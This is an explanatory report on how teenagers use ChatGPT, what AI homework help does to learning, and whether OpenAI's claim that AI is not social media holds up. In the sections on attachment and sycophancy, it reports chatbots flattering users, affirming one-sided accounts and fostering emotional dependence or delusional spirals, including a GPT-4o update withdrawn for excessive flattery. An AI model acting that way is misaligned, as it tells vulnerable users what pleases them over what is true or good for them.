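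The undergraduates worked in a supervised room and knew a test was coming. Contractor and Reyes also looked at six experiments that steered people towards using an AI tool to learn instead of to get answers. Steering raised later test scores in four and made no clear difference in the other two. One of the four was a reading experiment in secondary schools that required students to take notes. According to a summary in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025), students who took notes, with or without a chatbot, did better three days later than those who only asked the chatbot questions.

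### What happens when students use AI as they like

Trials like these show what a tool can do when researchers set up the session. Only weaker kinds of evidence are available on how teenagers use AI for ordinary homework.

In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a Chinese county over 30 months. During that time, the share using AI rose from almost none to about 80%. The students chose their own tools, such as the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek. After they started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months, compared with students who never started using it.

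About 81% of the AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest students without AI, which strongly suggests copying. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. Students in the lower grades lost more than older students.

Nobody assigned these students to use AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in school. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The researchers found that average exam scores dropped by 1.4 standard deviations, which would take a student from the middle of the group to about the bottom tenth. They explain that averaging across subjects inflates this figure, and that the drop within a single subject is about half as big. That would still be enormous in a field where the median trial changes test scores by 0.10 standard deviations. The pattern is more convincing than the size of the effect,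 especially because it matches what happened in Turkey.

American data suggest something similar. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, where Cosyn and Kurd-Misto work. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to give to one. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the time high school students spent on a word problem fell by 31% in the three years after ChatGPT came out, while time on graphing problems stayed about the same.

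On supervised college placement tests, the share of word problems that students got right fell from about 80% to about 60%, but scores on graphing problems did not fall. The researchers could not see whether students were using AI, but lost schooling in the pandemic or distraction by phones should have lowered scores on both kinds of problem.

### Cognitive offloading

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to a tool, such as a shopping list or a calculator. It does little harm when the work is not what the person is trying to learn. A student who uses a calculator in a physics problem can still learn the physics, but one who uses it for times tables probably won't learn them. Teachers usually assign homework so that students learn by doing the work themselves.

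People often cite a *JAMA Pediatrics* article on this risk, *Adolescent Health and Generative AI*, published online in November 2025. In it, Nagata, Memon and colleagues (2026) listed cognitive offloading among AI's potential harms to adolescents. They wrote that teens who rely on AI instead of their own ideas may think less critically, and that this "may inhibit young people's cognitive development".

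The article is an opinion piece that cites no study for that claim. Nagata and colleagues acknowledged that there was little or no empirical evidence on AI's health effects. They also listed some offloading as a benefit, because AI could do tedious calculations and leave teens more time for creative work, and they warned against calling AI simply good or bad for adolescents. It is reasonable to cite the article for a concern that deserves research, but not for a finding that AI damages teenagers' thinking.

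The exam results suggest that students who have AI do their practice learn less of that material. In the Chinese study, the losses on entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size. School exams can't show whether these students also become worse at thinking in general.

### What a teen can expect at home

The clearest condition for learning with AI is that the student tries the problem before seeing an answer. Study Mode can encourage this at home if it is turned on. A parent with a linked account can make it the default for new chats, but a teen who wants a finished answer can still open another chatbot.

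The successful school tools also drew on correct solutions, exam criteria or teachers' notes. This probably matters less than it did with GPT-4, because current models can solve school problems reliably. ChatGPT still lacks information about which method the teacher wants unless the teen supplies the class notes.

Supervision is the hardest condition to meet at home. In Turkey, a teacher and another member of staff kept students off other websites, and in Taipei the platform blocked copying. According to OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026), American prompts about classwork and homework climb on Sunday evenings, when no teacher is around. Upcoming exams don't seem to be enough to prevent copying, either. The Chinese students had monthly exams and entrance exams that decided which high school or college they could attend, but most of those who used AI still appear to have copied.

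A teen who wants to understand algebra and has nobody at home to ask could learn a lot from ChatGPT with Study Mode on. A teen who mainly wants to finish the homework will probably learn less with ChatGPT than without it, and reminders may not change that. Parents can check whether their teen is learning by asking them to solve a similar problem without ChatGPT.

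## What do teenagers use ChatGPT for?

Most teenagers who use ChatGPT use it at least partly for schoolwork and looking things up. A minority of teens also use chatbots for company or emotional support. The claim that ChatGPT is mainly a study tool for teens depends on how they divide their time between these uses, which OpenAI's headline figure doesn't show.

### The 9-in-10 figure

OpenAI reported in its July post that, within a single week, nearly nine in ten teen users use ChatGPT for at least one of four purposes: learning, information, skill-building or productivity. This is the post's only statistic on teens' use, and OpenAI didn't explain how it measured this or what each category includes.

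The figure is a share of teens, not of messages or minutes, and a single use in the week is apparently enough to be counted. A girl who asks for the capital of Peru on Monday and then spends every evening telling ChatGPT about a break-up is among the nine in ten. The categories are also very broad. "Information" could cover a bus timetable, the side effects of a medicine, or perhaps a question about why her friends ignore her, so it is a little surprising that one teen in ten did none of these things.

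An invented example shows how much the figure leaves open. Suppose 1,000 teens use ChatGPT in a week and fall into three groups:

| Invented group | Teens | Homework and information messages | Personal messages | Messages for fun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework and information only | 750 | 7,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Homework and personal talk | 130 | 1,300 | 10,400 | 0 |
| Jokes and stories only | 120 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |
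| Total | 1,000 | 8,800 | 10,400 | 1,200 |

In this example, 880 of the 1,000 teens (88%) use ChatGPT for learning or information. Yet just over half of all messages are personal, because 130 teens send 80 personal messages each. If those 130 teens had sent only five each, personal messages would make up about 6% of the total, and the headline figure would still be 88%.

Lauren Jonas told Semafor that teens use OpenAI's tools mainly for schoolwork, which suggests that schoolwork takes up most of their messages or time. The 9-in-10 figure can't show this, because schoolwork is only part of what OpenAI counted. Jonas may well be right, since OpenAI can see far more data than it put in the post. Whether heavy schoolwork use would make AI unlike social media is a separate question.

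OpenAI's usage figures also depend on whom it counts as a teen. The company uses the age information on the account, a verified age or age prediction, according to its help page *ChatGPT for Teens*. If the figures rely on the same signals, they leave out a 15-year-old who signed up as a 20-year-old and whom age prediction missed. Such teens may not be typical, since someone who wants romantic roleplay has more reason to lie about their age than someone who wants help with algebra. Teens can also use ChatGPT without logging in, which Common Sense Media raised as a possible way around the homework reminders. OpenAI would have trouble identifying those users as teens.

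### OpenAI's first report on teen use

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI published *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, a post about the first weeks of ChatGPT for Teens. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story, the company said that teens spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

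If the figure of fifteen minutes a day is right, the typical teen is not spending whole evenings with ChatGPT, but a small group could still be using it very heavily. For example, the average would be 14 minutes if 900 teens spent 5 minutes a day and 100 spent 95. A teen who used ChatGPT only on Sunday, for about an hour and a half, would also average 14 minutes a day over the week.

Data from outside OpenAI also suggest that use is this uneven. *Around half of US teens are using AI chatbots* (Milton) describes a study of nearly 6,500 Americans aged 4 to 17, based on data from a parental monitoring app on their phones. Half of the 15- to 17-year-olds and 42% of those aged 13 and 14 used AI chatbots. According to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026), the young people who used AI apps spent an average of 2.37 minutes a day on them. The median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. The average was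 much higher because a few people used the apps far more than everyone else, some for over 40 minutes a day.

These times are much shorter than OpenAI's, but the two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict. The study covered phones, so it would have missed homework done on a laptop, and it included children too young for ChatGPT. Its data are from September 2024 to April 2025, when fewer teens were using AI. Families who install a monitoring app may also be stricter than most.

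Even 2% of ChatGPT's teenage users could be a lot of people. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users of all ages, and 2% of a million teens is 20,000. Reuters did not report the period the figure covers. If 2% of teens pass three hours without a break on a given day, many more will do so at some point in a year. The three-hour threshold also excludes a teen who talks to ChatGPT for an hour every night before bed, although that habit might worry a parent more than one long Sunday spent revising for an exam.

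### Do break reminders work?

The break-reminder figure is the hardest of the three to interpret because some teens who see a reminder have already been using ChatGPT for a long time and were about to stop anyway.

To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would need a comparison group. It could withhold the reminder from a random sample of long conversations and see how many stopped in the same five minutes. Suppose 48% stopped after a reminder. If 45% stopped without one, the reminder made a difference in only 3 conversations out of 100. If 15% stopped without one, it made a difference in 33.

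Reuters wrote that OpenAI meant the figure to show that its measures were working, but it can't show that without a comparison group. By the same figure, teens kept going for at least another five minutes in more than half of these conversations. It would also help to know how long the breaks lasted, since a teen can close one chat and open another a minute later.

OpenAI also said that users with access to ChatGPT for Teens sent more education-related messages and used tools such as Study Mode more. This is better evidence in principle because it involves a comparison, but its strength depends on who was in the other group. OpenAI began the rollout in August, and American teens go back to school in August and September, so a simple before-and-after comparison would show more homework questions even if the new features did nothing. A comparison between teens who already had the features and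 similar teens who were still waiting for them would be much more convincing.

### What teens told Pew

The best independent figures come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Its online survey of 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025 and had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The polling company Ipsos recruited the teens through their parents, who belonged to a nationally representative panel.

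Pew Research Center (2025) reported that 64% of the teens it surveyed used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 12% used them several times a day and another 4% "almost constantly". More of the teens had used ChatGPT (59%) than any of its rivals, including Google's Gemini (23%) and Meta AI (20%).

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reported what the same teens used chatbots for. Pew asked the teens whether they had ever used one for each purpose, and asked their parents whether they would be OK with it. The third column below is approximate because it divides Pew's figures by the 64% of teens who use chatbots.

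| Purpose | Share of all teens | Share of teens who use chatbots | Parents who would be OK with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 57% | 89% | 79% |
| Help with schoolwork | 54% | 84% | 58% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | 73% | 69% |
| Casual conversation | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Emotional support or advice | 12% | 19% | 18% |

Pew's figure for teenagers who have looked for information, 89%, is close to OpenAI's figure of nearly nine in ten, although Pew asked about any use ever and OpenAI counted a single week. The similarity still makes OpenAI's figure quite believable.

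Pew's results give less support to the claim that teens *mainly* use chatbots for schoolwork. Nearly three-quarters of the teens who use chatbots have used one for fun, almost as many as have used one for school. Like OpenAI, Pew counted people, so a teen who used a chatbot for fun once counts the same as one who does so every night.

McClain and colleagues asked teens how much of their schoolwork they do with a chatbot's help. One in ten said all or most of it, 21% said some and 23% said a little. These figures don't measure how much of teens' chatbot use is for schoolwork, since a teen who gets help with only a little of her homework may use ChatGPT for nothing else.

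Teens can also use ChatGPT for schoolwork without learning. In the survey, 59% of teens thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, though they may have overestimated or underestimated this. A teen who pastes in an assignment and copies out the answer would presumably count towards OpenAI's figure under productivity, if not under learning.

More recently, Common Sense Media found that 67% of American children aged 9 to 17 had used AI chatbots, and that 40% named ChatGPT as one of them, according to *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens* (Pedro, 2026), a post on an education blog. The share using chatbots is slightly higher than Pew's even though the group includes children under 13, which suggests that use has grown since 2025. The share naming ChatGPT is lower than Pew's, probably at least partly because of those younger children. Pedro did not give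 the sample size or the exact question, so small differences between the two surveys mean little.

### Emotional support and companionship

By autumn 2025, about one in eight American teens had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. McClain and colleagues found that 58% of parents were not OK with this use, the only one on Pew's list that a majority rejected.

Black teens were more likely to have sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot (21%) than Hispanic teens (13%) or white teens (8%). Parents in households earning under $30,000 a year were more likely to be comfortable with teens doing this (30%) than those in households earning $75,000 or more (18%). The reasons aren't clear from the survey, but one possibility is that poorer families find it harder to get a counsellor or therapist.

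The 12% could overstate serious emotional use, because it includes anyone who had ever asked for advice, even once about something minor. It could also be too low, because Ipsos reached the teens through their parents, and some may not have wanted to admit at home that they confide in a chatbot. Only 51% of the parents said their teen used chatbots at all, 13 points below the teens' own answer, so many parents don't know what their children do with AI.

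Another difficulty is that Pew asked about chatbots in general, giving ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples. ChatGPT and Copilot are general-purpose chatbots. Character.ai is known for chats with invented characters and is usually grouped with companion apps, which companies market as a friend or partner to talk to. A teen who had long conversations with a character and used ChatGPT only for chemistry would still be part of the 12%.

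The monitoring study recorded apps by name. Contemporary Pediatrics reported that seven of the 17 AI apps with at least ten users were marketed for companionship. But ChatGPT was by far the most common app, and 78.8% of the AI users had opened it, so at least some of the emotional conversations in Pew's survey very likely took place on ChatGPT.

When ChatGPT for Teens came out, AP (2026) also described teenagers as already using AI for schoolwork, questions about daily life "and even companionship". OpenAI seems to take the use of ChatGPT for companionship seriously, since it promised that the new version would behave less like a "friend", according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

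In the invented example, personal conversation makes up half of teens' messages. The true share is probably lower, but the surveys can't rule out half. In the example, 13% of the teens had long personal conversations in one week. In Pew's survey, about 19% of chatbot users had *ever* asked for emotional support or advice, and 25% had ever chatted casually. For the example to be realistic, many of those teens would have to do so every week and write a lot.

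### What OpenAI could publish

Only OpenAI has teens' conversations with ChatGPT. Surveys rely on teens' memory and honesty, and phone data like those in the monitoring study show how long an app was open but not what the teen used it for.

The most useful figures OpenAI could publish are the shares of teens' messages and time that go to each purpose, with clearly defined categories and separate ones for emotional support and companionship. It could also report the median time per day, the time spent by the heaviest 1% of users, and what those heavy users talk about, since three hours spent on a history project calls for a very different response from three hours spent talking about loneliness. Separate figures for each age would also be useful, because a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old probably use ChatGPT differently.

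OpenAI could also report how often teens who first use ChatGPT for homework later talk to it about personal matters, as Adam Raine's parents say he did, and whether they do so in the same chat or a separate one.

OpenAI could publish such totals without releasing private chats. Anthropic had Claude assess a million conversations for its study of how users improve, and OpenAI could similarly have a model sort teens' messages by topic. The model would make some mistakes, particularly with a message like "I can't do this any more", which could be about a maths problem or something much worse. Outside researchers could check a sample, with consent, as the team in Estonia is doing with students' chat logs.

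The 9-in-10 figure could be true whether personal conversation makes up about 5% of teens' messages or 50%. Jonas's description would be accurate at 5%, if schoolwork made up most of the rest, but wrong at 50%.

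## Is AI different from social media?

Unlike Instagram or TikTok, ChatGPT has no feed of other people's posts and no classmates to judge what a teen writes. But conversations with a chatbot can themselves do harm, and some of the qualities that make it a patient homework helper also make it easy to become attached to.

Lauren Jonas told Semafor that "AI is not social media", which could mean that AI has a different purpose, a different design, different harms or a need for different rules. The only reason given in the article is that teens mainly use OpenAI's tools for schoolwork. That supports a difference in purpose but not the other three. AI could also be very different from social media and still be more dangerous.

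### How OpenAI has used the claim

OpenAI has mostly used the claim in arguments about regulation. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in support of Senate Bill 1119, which deals with chatbots and children's safety. The company praised the bill because it "appropriately recognizes that AI is not social media", and contrasted the bill with laws about addictive feeds. Three days later, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, repeated the phrase in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026).

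Pragya Misra, OpenAI's head of strategy and global affairs in India, had similarly argued in February that AI shouldn't be regulated like social media (Bose, 2026, *Don't regulate AI like social media, says OpenAI's Pragya Misra*). Misra also acknowledged that young users' dependency on AI is a growing concern, and said that psychologists and therapists advise the company on sensitive replies. Dependency is also one of the main complaints about social media, so Misra's case for different rules can't be that AI has none of the same problems.

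The argument goes back at least to May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal brought up the government's failure to regulate social media in time, and Altman answered that AI was different, according to Free Press Journal's *Treat ChatGPT like a tool not a creature*. Rappler quoted Altman calling ChatGPT "a single-player experience". Altman also said that OpenAI had no advertising business, so it wasn't building profiles of its users or trying to get them to use ChatGPT more. He said the company would love them to use it less, because it was short of chips.

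Altman's version is more useful than Jonas's because it gives a reason why the two industries would behave differently. But it has become less convincing now that OpenAI sells advertising.

### Comparing the products

The table compares a typical social media app with ChatGPT as OpenAI intends it to work on a teen's account.

| | Instagram or TikTok | ChatGPT on a teen's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the content | Mostly other users | The model, in reply to the teen |
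| What comes next | The app chooses another post | The teen writes another message |
| Who sees what the teen writes | Friends, classmates, sometimes strangers | Usually no other user |
| Public judgement | Likes, comments, follower counts | None |
| How the company earns money | Mostly advertising | Subscriptions, with no ads for teens |
| What it remembers | Mainly what the teen watches, likes and follows | What the teen has said, if memory is on |
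| How it speaks | In many people's voices, some of them hostile | In one voice, usually friendly, addressed to the teen |

The companies' measures of success are harder to compare. Social media companies have traditionally reported daily users and time spent. OpenAI says on its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, "We don't optimize for time spent." But like social media companies, it often advertises usage figures, such as how many people use ChatGPT each week.

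Some lawmakers don't believe that OpenAI is indifferent to how much people use its product. In October 2025, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica from ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan accused the company of choosing "usage-maxxing" over safety. The announcement concerned adults, so it is weak evidence about what OpenAI wants from teenagers.

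### What teens gain from having no feed and no audience

A girl who posts a photo on Instagram may spend the evening checking who has liked it, and a classmate can mock it or pass it around. If she asks ChatGPT a basic question about fractions, none of her classmates will know, which is an advantage, especially for a student too embarrassed to ask in class.

Worries about social media have centred on time spent, mental health, privacy, cyberbullying and predators, according to the Associated Press report *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). A private chat with an AI largely removes bullies and predators, at least while the teen is using it. It also removes the stream of photos of other people's holidays and bodies that teens can compare themselves with.

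The lack of a feed should also limit how long teenagers spend with AI. TikTok plays another video whether or not the viewer asked for one, but a student using AI for a homework problem is done once it is solved. OpenAI reports average use of under 15 minutes a day, which is consistent with short, practical visits.

Still, a conversation has no fixed end either. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT and concluded that its design keeps conversations going. The chatbot followed the user from homework to relationships to politics, and it often ended a reply by offering to do more. A teen can accept by typing "yes", which takes little more effort than a swipe. OpenAI has since made break reminders more frequent, but they interrupt a long conversation without giving it a natural stopping point.

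An audience can also protect people. If a boy posts that he wants to hurt himself, a friend may see it and tell an adult, or a stranger may report it. Nobody he knows sees the same message if he sends it to ChatGPT, so his safety depends on the model's reply and on whether OpenAI's systems flag the message. He may also write more openly to ChatGPT because he thinks nobody is watching. Adam Raine's parents allege something similar in their lawsuit.

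### Attachment and sycophancy

Some critics consider chatbots more dangerous than social media. Luscombe (2026) covered a Common Sense Media summit under the headline *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*. In March 2025, Platformer's newsletter article *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* predicted that chatbots would become more engaging than social media feeds because they adapt to each user, have realistic voices and nearly always affirm what the user says.

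Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, gives a more careful version of this argument in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025), writing that chatbots feel like companions because they are always available, remember the user and rarely disagree. All three are product choices, and each can help a teen or make things worse, depending on the limits the company sets. Friends, by contrast, get tired, change the subject and sometimes tell you that you're wrong. Vaishnavi J recommended that chatbots imitate this by pausing when a conversation becomes intense, gently challenging the user and pointing them to other people.

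Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, arises partly from training. Developers use people's ratings of replies to improve a model, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that the Raines blame, and withdrew it within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

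One of the closer resemblances between AI and social media is that both can end up giving people what pleases them now at the expense of what is good for them. This can happen because a feed learns from what people click on, and a chatbot can learn from what people rate highly. But a chatbot writes something new for the person using it, while a feed can only choose among existing posts.

Suppose a teen tells ChatGPT that her friends left her out of a party and must all hate her. A social media feed might show her more sad videos, but it wouldn't answer her. A sycophantic chatbot could say her friends sound cruel and she deserves better, after hearing only her side. A good friend would probably ask what happened, and might know that she wasn't invited because the party was for the swimming team.

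Researchers at Stanford have studied people who went through "delusional spirals" with chatbots, in which a false belief becomes stronger over many conversations. Most of these people believed the chatbot was sentient and formed a strong bond with it. The researchers warn that a chatbot encourages delusional thinking when it supports everything a user says, and they recommend that chatbots not form romantic or even platonic relationships with users. Because they chose people who had already had a spiral, their work shows how one can develop, but not how often it happens or whether teenagers are more at risk.

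Two studies from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI looked at more ordinary users. One analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed about 4,000 users, while the other followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Heavy use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, Platformer and Storyboard18 reported. However, people largely chose how long to talk to ChatGPT, so the association may exist because lonely people talk to it more. Research on social media has had the same trouble separating cause from effect for years. The people in the four-week study were also adults, not teenagers.

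A 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times compares chatbots to recreational drugs, which many people use without becoming addicted but which ruin some people's lives. Based on clinical opinion rather than measurement, it suggests that chatbots can lead to harmful compulsive use, especially among the young.

OpenAI clearly accepts that attachment to ChatGPT is a risk. Its rules for teen accounts, as OpenAI described them in August 2026, forbid ChatGPT from talking romantically, fostering emotional dependence or suggesting that it has feelings. A search engine or a photo feed would not need such rules. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported on a test in which ChatGPT's guardrails did not work as promised.

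ChatGPT's memory can both protect and harm teenagers. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI argued that memory is part of a safe product because it helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and apply safeguards consistently. This is plausible, since a remark about not eating lunch is more worrying from a teen who has made it every day for two weeks. But memory is one of the features that the Raines blame for their son's death. OpenAI's defence would be stronger with data on how often memory helps ChatGPT notice problems it would otherwise miss.

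So the harms are at least partly different, but none of this research compares chatbots with social media directly, so it can't show which is worse for a typical teen. A teen who is being bullied online might well be better off talking to ChatGPT. But a chatbot that is always available and agreeable could be worse than Instagram for a teen who is lonely and already withdrawing from other people.

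### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, ad sales had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gave totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers so far.

The ads appear below ChatGPT's replies to adults on the Free plan and on Go, a paid plan. OpenAI chooses ads partly based on what the user is discussing. If ad personalisation is on, OpenAI can also use past chats and memory. OpenAI says that advertisers cannot see the chats or influence the replies, and that it keeps ads away from conversations about mental health and other sensitive topics.

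Advertisers can pay for every thousand times an ad appears or for every click, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). An auction chooses among competing ads by weighing each bid against the ad's relevance to the conversation. Under either payment method, OpenAI tends to earn more when people see more ads, so it now has a financial reason to want adults to send more messages. Its promise not to optimise for time spent may be sincere, but Altman's point in 2023 was that the company had no incentive to do so.

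Just before the test began, Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argued that AI companies were copying social media's way of making money from attention. It also noted that Altman had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling".

OpenAI does not show ads, on any plan, to accounts that it identifies as belonging to under-18s. When a teen on a free account talks to the AI for an extra hour, the company pays for the computing power and earns no ad revenue. Instagram has no comparable incentive to let teens log off, so this is good evidence for Jonas's side.

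The rule has gaps. ChatGPT shows ads to some people who haven't logged in, and Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that American advertisers can reach those users. OpenAI says these ads are suitable for all audiences, but a 15-year-old who doesn't log in could still see them. A teen whose account is treated as an adult's could get ads based on personal conversations. Senator Markey's office warned in a January 2026 letter about chatbot ads that companies could exploit a user's emotional attachment by making a promotion look like a friend's recommendation. OpenAI addresses that worry by labeling ads and separating them from replies, provided it keeps doing both.

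Keeping ads away from teenagers is only a company policy. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says ads are "not currently shown to teens in any tier". OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August 2026 (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*), though the teen rule still stood in October.

Even if it shows teens no ads, OpenAI benefits when they get used to ChatGPT, because they can become paying customers or see ads once they turn 18. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, discussed this kind of incentive with Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media in June 2026, in OpenAI's *A Conversation with Common Sense Media's Bruce Reed about Youth Safety* (2026). One argument in that conversation was that AI is not like tobacco, because an AI company doesn't have to addict people when they are young in order to keep them. That is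 probably right for a product with so many practical uses, but the company can still benefit if people form the habit young.

### Sora and group chats

OpenAI ran its own social media app, Sora, for about seven months after launching it in the autumn of 2025. People could make realistic videos from written prompts, share them and watch other people's in a feed. VentureBeat called it an "AI video generation app and social network".

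Sora users could upload their face and voice as a "cameo" and let others put them into new videos. Common Sense Media described Sora as a social media platform and rated it "Unacceptable Risk", warning that cameos exposed teens to deepfakes and bullying. ChatGPT had a less severe rating at the time, "High Risk", which was one of several signs that Sora's safeguards were weaker.

OpenAI gave teens on Sora much the same protections that social media companies use. It turned off infinite scroll by default, stopped adults from starting private messages with teens and did not recommend teens' accounts to adults. Parents could turn off the personalised feed. OpenAI needed these sensible measures because an AI product can have a feed, an audience and strangers, like Instagram.

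OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and save computing power. That explanation does not suggest that OpenAI had decided to stay out of social media for teenagers' sake. The app had been closed for less than three months when Jonas spoke to Semafor in July.

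ChatGPT has had a small social feature since November 2025, when OpenAI introduced group chats, in which several people talk to one another and to the chatbot. Because people join by invitation, a group chat is closer to a messaging app than to a public feed. But a teen in a group chat still has an audience, which could tease or pressure them. *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which sets out what teens and adults each get, has no entry for group chats.

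### Should AI face different rules?

Some rules for social media make little sense for ChatGPT. A ban on autoplay or personalised feeds for teens would barely affect a conversation. Social media companies also moderate largely by looking for bad posts, but Vaishnavi J points out that a chatbot can encourage an unhealthy dependence without producing a single message that anyone would report. A regulator would have to look at whole conversations and how they change over weeks.

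In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues that many chatbot bills wrongly copy approaches that were already ineffective for social media, including age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

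OpenAI's position is less sweeping than its slogan that AI is not social media. In the letter that makes this claim, OpenAI endorses requirements to determine users' ages, protect teens from harmful content, limit targeted advertising and submit to independent audits. All of these would be equally reasonable for Instagram, and the first two are close to what Ambrose calls transplanted social media policy.

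The need for outside audits may be the most important similarity between the two industries. Belli (2026) co-founded a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, and writes from that experience in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Social media companies began to give researchers access to internal data, but no US law required it, so they could withdraw that access at any time. OpenAI has the same control over the evidence on how teens use ChatGPT, most of which only it holds.

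Not all of the bill's supporters separate AI from social media as OpenAI does. In the October 2025 statement, Bauer-Kahan, one of the three legislators OpenAI thanked for their work on the bill, grouped Adam Raine with more than 150 other children who died from "social media and AI harms".

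## Which mistakes of social media does OpenAI say it is avoiding?

OpenAI has named two mistakes in broad terms. It says that companies and governments waited too long to examine how social media affected children, and that social media companies designed their products to hold people's attention. It has said much less about which decisions were wrong, and the lawsuits against Meta are far more specific about them.

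Lauren Jonas told Semafor that OpenAI wants to avoid "the mistakes that were made before us", but the article gives no examples. The July post doesn't mention social media.

### What OpenAI has said about social media

In the March 2026 Japanese edition of its Teen Safety Blueprint, OpenAI wrote that neither governments nor companies had looked hard at what social media was doing to children until long after it had become widespread. This complaint is about timing and doesn't identify anything that a company should have built differently.

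In May 2026, OpenAI wrote in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) that social media was "fundamentally designed to capture attention and maximize engagement". It also said there was a "rare window" to put safeguards in place "from the outset", although ChatGPT was already three and a half years old.

OpenAI was more specific when it released its own social media app, Sora, in September 2025. It listed "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation" among its worries, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'* (2025). According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026), Altman got "addicted" to TikTok while studying it for Sora and deleted it after a three-hour session. The Next Web gave the same problem as OpenAI's reason for closing Sora, but Axios had reported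 a different reason.

OpenAI comes closest to listing the lessons of social media in its summary of the June 2026 event at which Chris Lehane interviewed Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media. The summary mentions age assurance (finding out which users are children), parental controls, monitoring, and avoiding incentives such as targeted advertising to children. Reed doesn't speak for OpenAI, but the company published the summary and its own measures are largely similar.

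### What the states accused Meta of

By November 2021, state attorneys general were investigating Instagram together, and in October 2023 a coalition of them sued Meta, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children*, 2026). They objected to features such as infinite scroll, notifications and recommendation algorithms, which they said kept children on the apps longer than was good for them.

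The states also alleged that Meta lied to families about safety and illegally collected data from children under 13, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta called the claims unsubstantiated. It also argued that it could not have misled anyone about "social media addiction" because that isn't a recognised psychiatric condition, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*Meta settles for $18 billion in claims*).

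The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, the same day OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing, so the court never decided whether the allegations were true.

In a separate case, a New Mexico judge said that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million and change its apps, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

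The August settlement is worth up to about $18 billion over ten years. Meta will pay roughly 70% of that unconditionally. It will pay the rest only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments, according to Meta (2026). The attorneys general said when they announced the deal that it needed court approval. Two days later, China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal judge had approved the main part.

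Under the settlement, teens get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and cannot use either between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees to lift the limits. The apps must also prompt them after every 15 minutes of continuous use, mute most notifications during school hours and hide like counts. Teens can choose a feed without personalised recommendations, but Meta can still personalise everyone else's feed and target advertisements.

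### Protecting teens before a product spreads

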